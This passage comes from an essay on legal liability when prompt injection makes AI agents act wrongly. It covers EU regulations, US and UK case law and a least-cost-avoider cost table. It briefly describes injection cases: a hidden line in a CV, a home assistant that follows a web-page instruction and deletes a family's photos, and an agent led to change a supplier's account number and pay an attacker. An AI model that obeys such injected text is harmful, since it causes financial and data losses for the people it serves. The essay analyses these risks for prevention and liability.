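The company that provides such a system must make it resistant to outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its behaviour (Article 15). The Act doesn't name prompt injection, but it mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and a hidden line in a CV seems to fit that description. If the system includes another company's tool or component, the two companies need a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs (Article 25). Makers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The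 deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26). A recruiter that builds its own scoring agent is both provider and deployer.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act punishes breaches mainly with fines, which don't compensate victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on compensation for harm from AI but withdrew it in 2025.

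The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to the accounts department's problem because it covers ordinary software, including a connector the firm installs. It mostly excludes services that run only on the provider's computers. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to supply products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access and limit the ways an attacker can get in. A database connector that comes with one credential for both reading and writing would be hard to justify under those rules, though they don't specifically require a read-only option.

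One duty under that Act is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so it need not be a programming error. Manufacturers could therefore find it difficult to argue that injections never count.

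The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Software counts as a product wherever it runs, and courts must consider the cybersecurity rules that bear on safety when deciding whether it is defective. The manufacturer also stays responsible for missing security updates while the product remains under its control. It can't reduce its liability by pointing to a hacker who exploited the defect, or exclude that liability by contract.

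But the firm can't recover its £40,000 under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use, so purely financial loss isn't covered. The directive might help a family whose home assistant followed an instruction on a web page and deleted their photographs. Google found instructions of this kind in its scan of the public web.

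### United States and United Kingdom

Courts have been unwilling to let companies blame their computers. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated, reasoning that a computer acts only on what people put into it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about refunds. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. That ruling doesn't bind British or American courts, but they could easily apply its reasoning.

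Agency law, which governs people who act for others, leads to much the same result. The leading American summary of the subject treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. Nearly every US state has also adopted a uniform law under which software can make a contract even if no person reviewed it. If a prompt injection caused a firm's assistant to order 500 boxes from an honest supplier, the supplier could plausibly hold the firm to the order, but the attacker couldn't, because of the fraud.

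A vendor can sometimes be its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against a company whose software screened job applicants, because employers had allegedly delegated their task of rejecting candidates to it. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, and it rests on employment law, so it gives limited help to a firm that has lost money.

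Nobody had attacked the software in any of these cases. A court dealing with an injected agent would have to decide whether the attacker's part changes the outcome, and it might learn more from older disputes about misdirected payments. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), fraudsters got into the email correspondence between a buyer and a seller and supplied new bank details, and the buyer sent them about $570,000. A federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer, which had the better chance of noticing that the details had changed. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a similar case, a US appeals court asked how far each side's carelessness had contributed and allowed for splitting the loss. In a dispute over an injected agent, the accounts department would be in the buyer's position.

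To win in negligence, the firm must show that somebody owed it a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. Both countries restrict such claims when the loss is only financial. British courts usually ask whether the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant, while many American courts hold parties who have a contract to its terms. The 12-month cap therefore tends to limit a negligence claim against the vendor. Negligence may matter more when someone else, such as a supplier whose prices leaked, sues the firm. The official guidance on agents could then be evidence of what reasonable care required.

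The bank is unlikely to be liable either. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must carry out its customer's genuine instruction and has no general duty to protect a customer who was tricked into giving it. In the United States, a business normally bears the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. Since October 2024, however, British banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses up to £85,000 for certain domestic payments that fraudsters deceive them into making. A firm with fewer than ten staff might qualify. The rule was written for people who are deceived, so it is unclear whether it covers a payment when only software was fooled.

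Consumer law helps individuals more than firms. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all the actions they have Claude take, but in Britain a court can refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat careless security as an unfair business practice, a power an appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The accounts department could cite such a case but couldn't bring one.

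A British business has some protection against another company's standard terms, which have to be reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error cost a council about £1.3 million, and the courts refused to enforce the £100,000 cap set by the supplier, a large company with £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap between two businesses of similar bargaining strength. A small firm would want a court to compare it with the council. However, Anthropic's terms for British customers choose Irish law and arbitration in Dublin, so the Act would probably not apply to those terms.

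### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

Lawyers and economists have a principle for cases like this, called the least-cost avoider. The loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A related test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

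*B* < *P* × *L*

The numbers below are invented to show the method. Suppose a firm like this one has a 2% chance each year of losing £40,000 to a payment triggered by injected instructions. The expected loss is 0.02 × £40,000, or £800 a year.

In one variant, the deployer granted payment rights the assistant didn't need. The clerk uses the assistant only to answer queries, but an administrator left the payment tool connected. In the other, the assistant needs to pay suppliers and look up their records, but the database connector offers no permission narrower than read and write access. The attacker uses the write access to change the account number before the assistant pays.

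| Variant | Who acts | Precaution | Cost per firm each year | Expected loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless payment rights | Deployer | Disconnect the payment tool | £50 | £800 |
| Needless payment rights | Model vendor | Train the model until half as many attacks succeed | £200 | £400 |
| No narrower permission | Deployer | Build and run a program that blocks changes to records | £3,000 | £800 |
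| No narrower permission | Tool provider | Make read-only access the default | £30 | £800 |
| No narrower permission | Model vendor | Train the model until half as many attacks succeed | £200 | £400 |

When an agent has payment rights it doesn't need, the deployer is clearly the least-cost avoider. The vendor's training would also pass Hand's test if nobody else took precautions, but once the deployer has disconnected the payment tool, the training prevents no further payment losses at that firm.

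If the connector offers no narrower permission, the firm could have prevented the loss only by spending £3,000 to avoid an expected loss of £800. The connector's maker might spend £60,000 a year to provide read-only access for 2,000 customers, or £30 each. If the model vendor also makes the connector, it should bear this loss as a tool provider, however well it trained the model.

Who bears the loss depends on how much the firm has at stake. If a firm could lose more than £150,000 in one attack, its expected loss is above £3,000 and the blocking program is worth its cost. The tool provider's fix is still cheaper, but a court could reasonably ask why a firm with so much at risk went ahead without either precaution.

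### Shared blame, a missing attacker and standard terms

Real losses seldom have a single cheapest avoider. Even with the bad connector, the firm could have telephoned the supplier about the new account number, and it would have less reason to call if the connector's maker always had to pay the whole loss. Courts can divide the loss instead. In Britain and most US states, a claimant who was partly at fault usually recovers less in negligence. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the firm, the firm could recover £30,000 of its £40,000, provided no contract prevented it. But to divide the loss sensibly, a court must know what each party could have done and at what cost, and much of that information is in the vendor's test results and the provider's logs.

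The attacker deserves most of the blame but can rarely be made to pay. In Britain, if two parties are responsible for the same damage, the victim can often recover all of it from either one, which then has to pursue the other for its share. The connector's maker could therefore end up paying the attacker's share. Some US states instead let a jury assign part of the fault to a wrongdoer who is not in court, and the victim does not recover that part. If the jury assigned the attacker 70%, the firm could recover no more than £12,000. Neither rule follows from the least-cost principle, which does not consider how blameworthy each party was.

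Standard contracts may cancel the principle's effect altogether. Suppose the connector costs £600 a year and its maker's terms also limit liability to 12 months' fees. With a 2% chance of loss, the maker's expected liability is £12 per customer, less than the £30 it would spend on read-only access. It has no financial reason to add the option unless customers or regulators demand it. Liability alone would justify the change only if the cap exceeded £1,500.

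Liability caps have some merit because the connector's maker can't tell how much each customer has at stake, and unlimited liability would raise the price for everyone, including firms that use the connector only to look things up. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap in exchange for a higher fee. A small accounts department usually has to accept the terms or choose another product, but it can at least ask its insurer whether its crime policy covers a payment that an attacker caused software to make.
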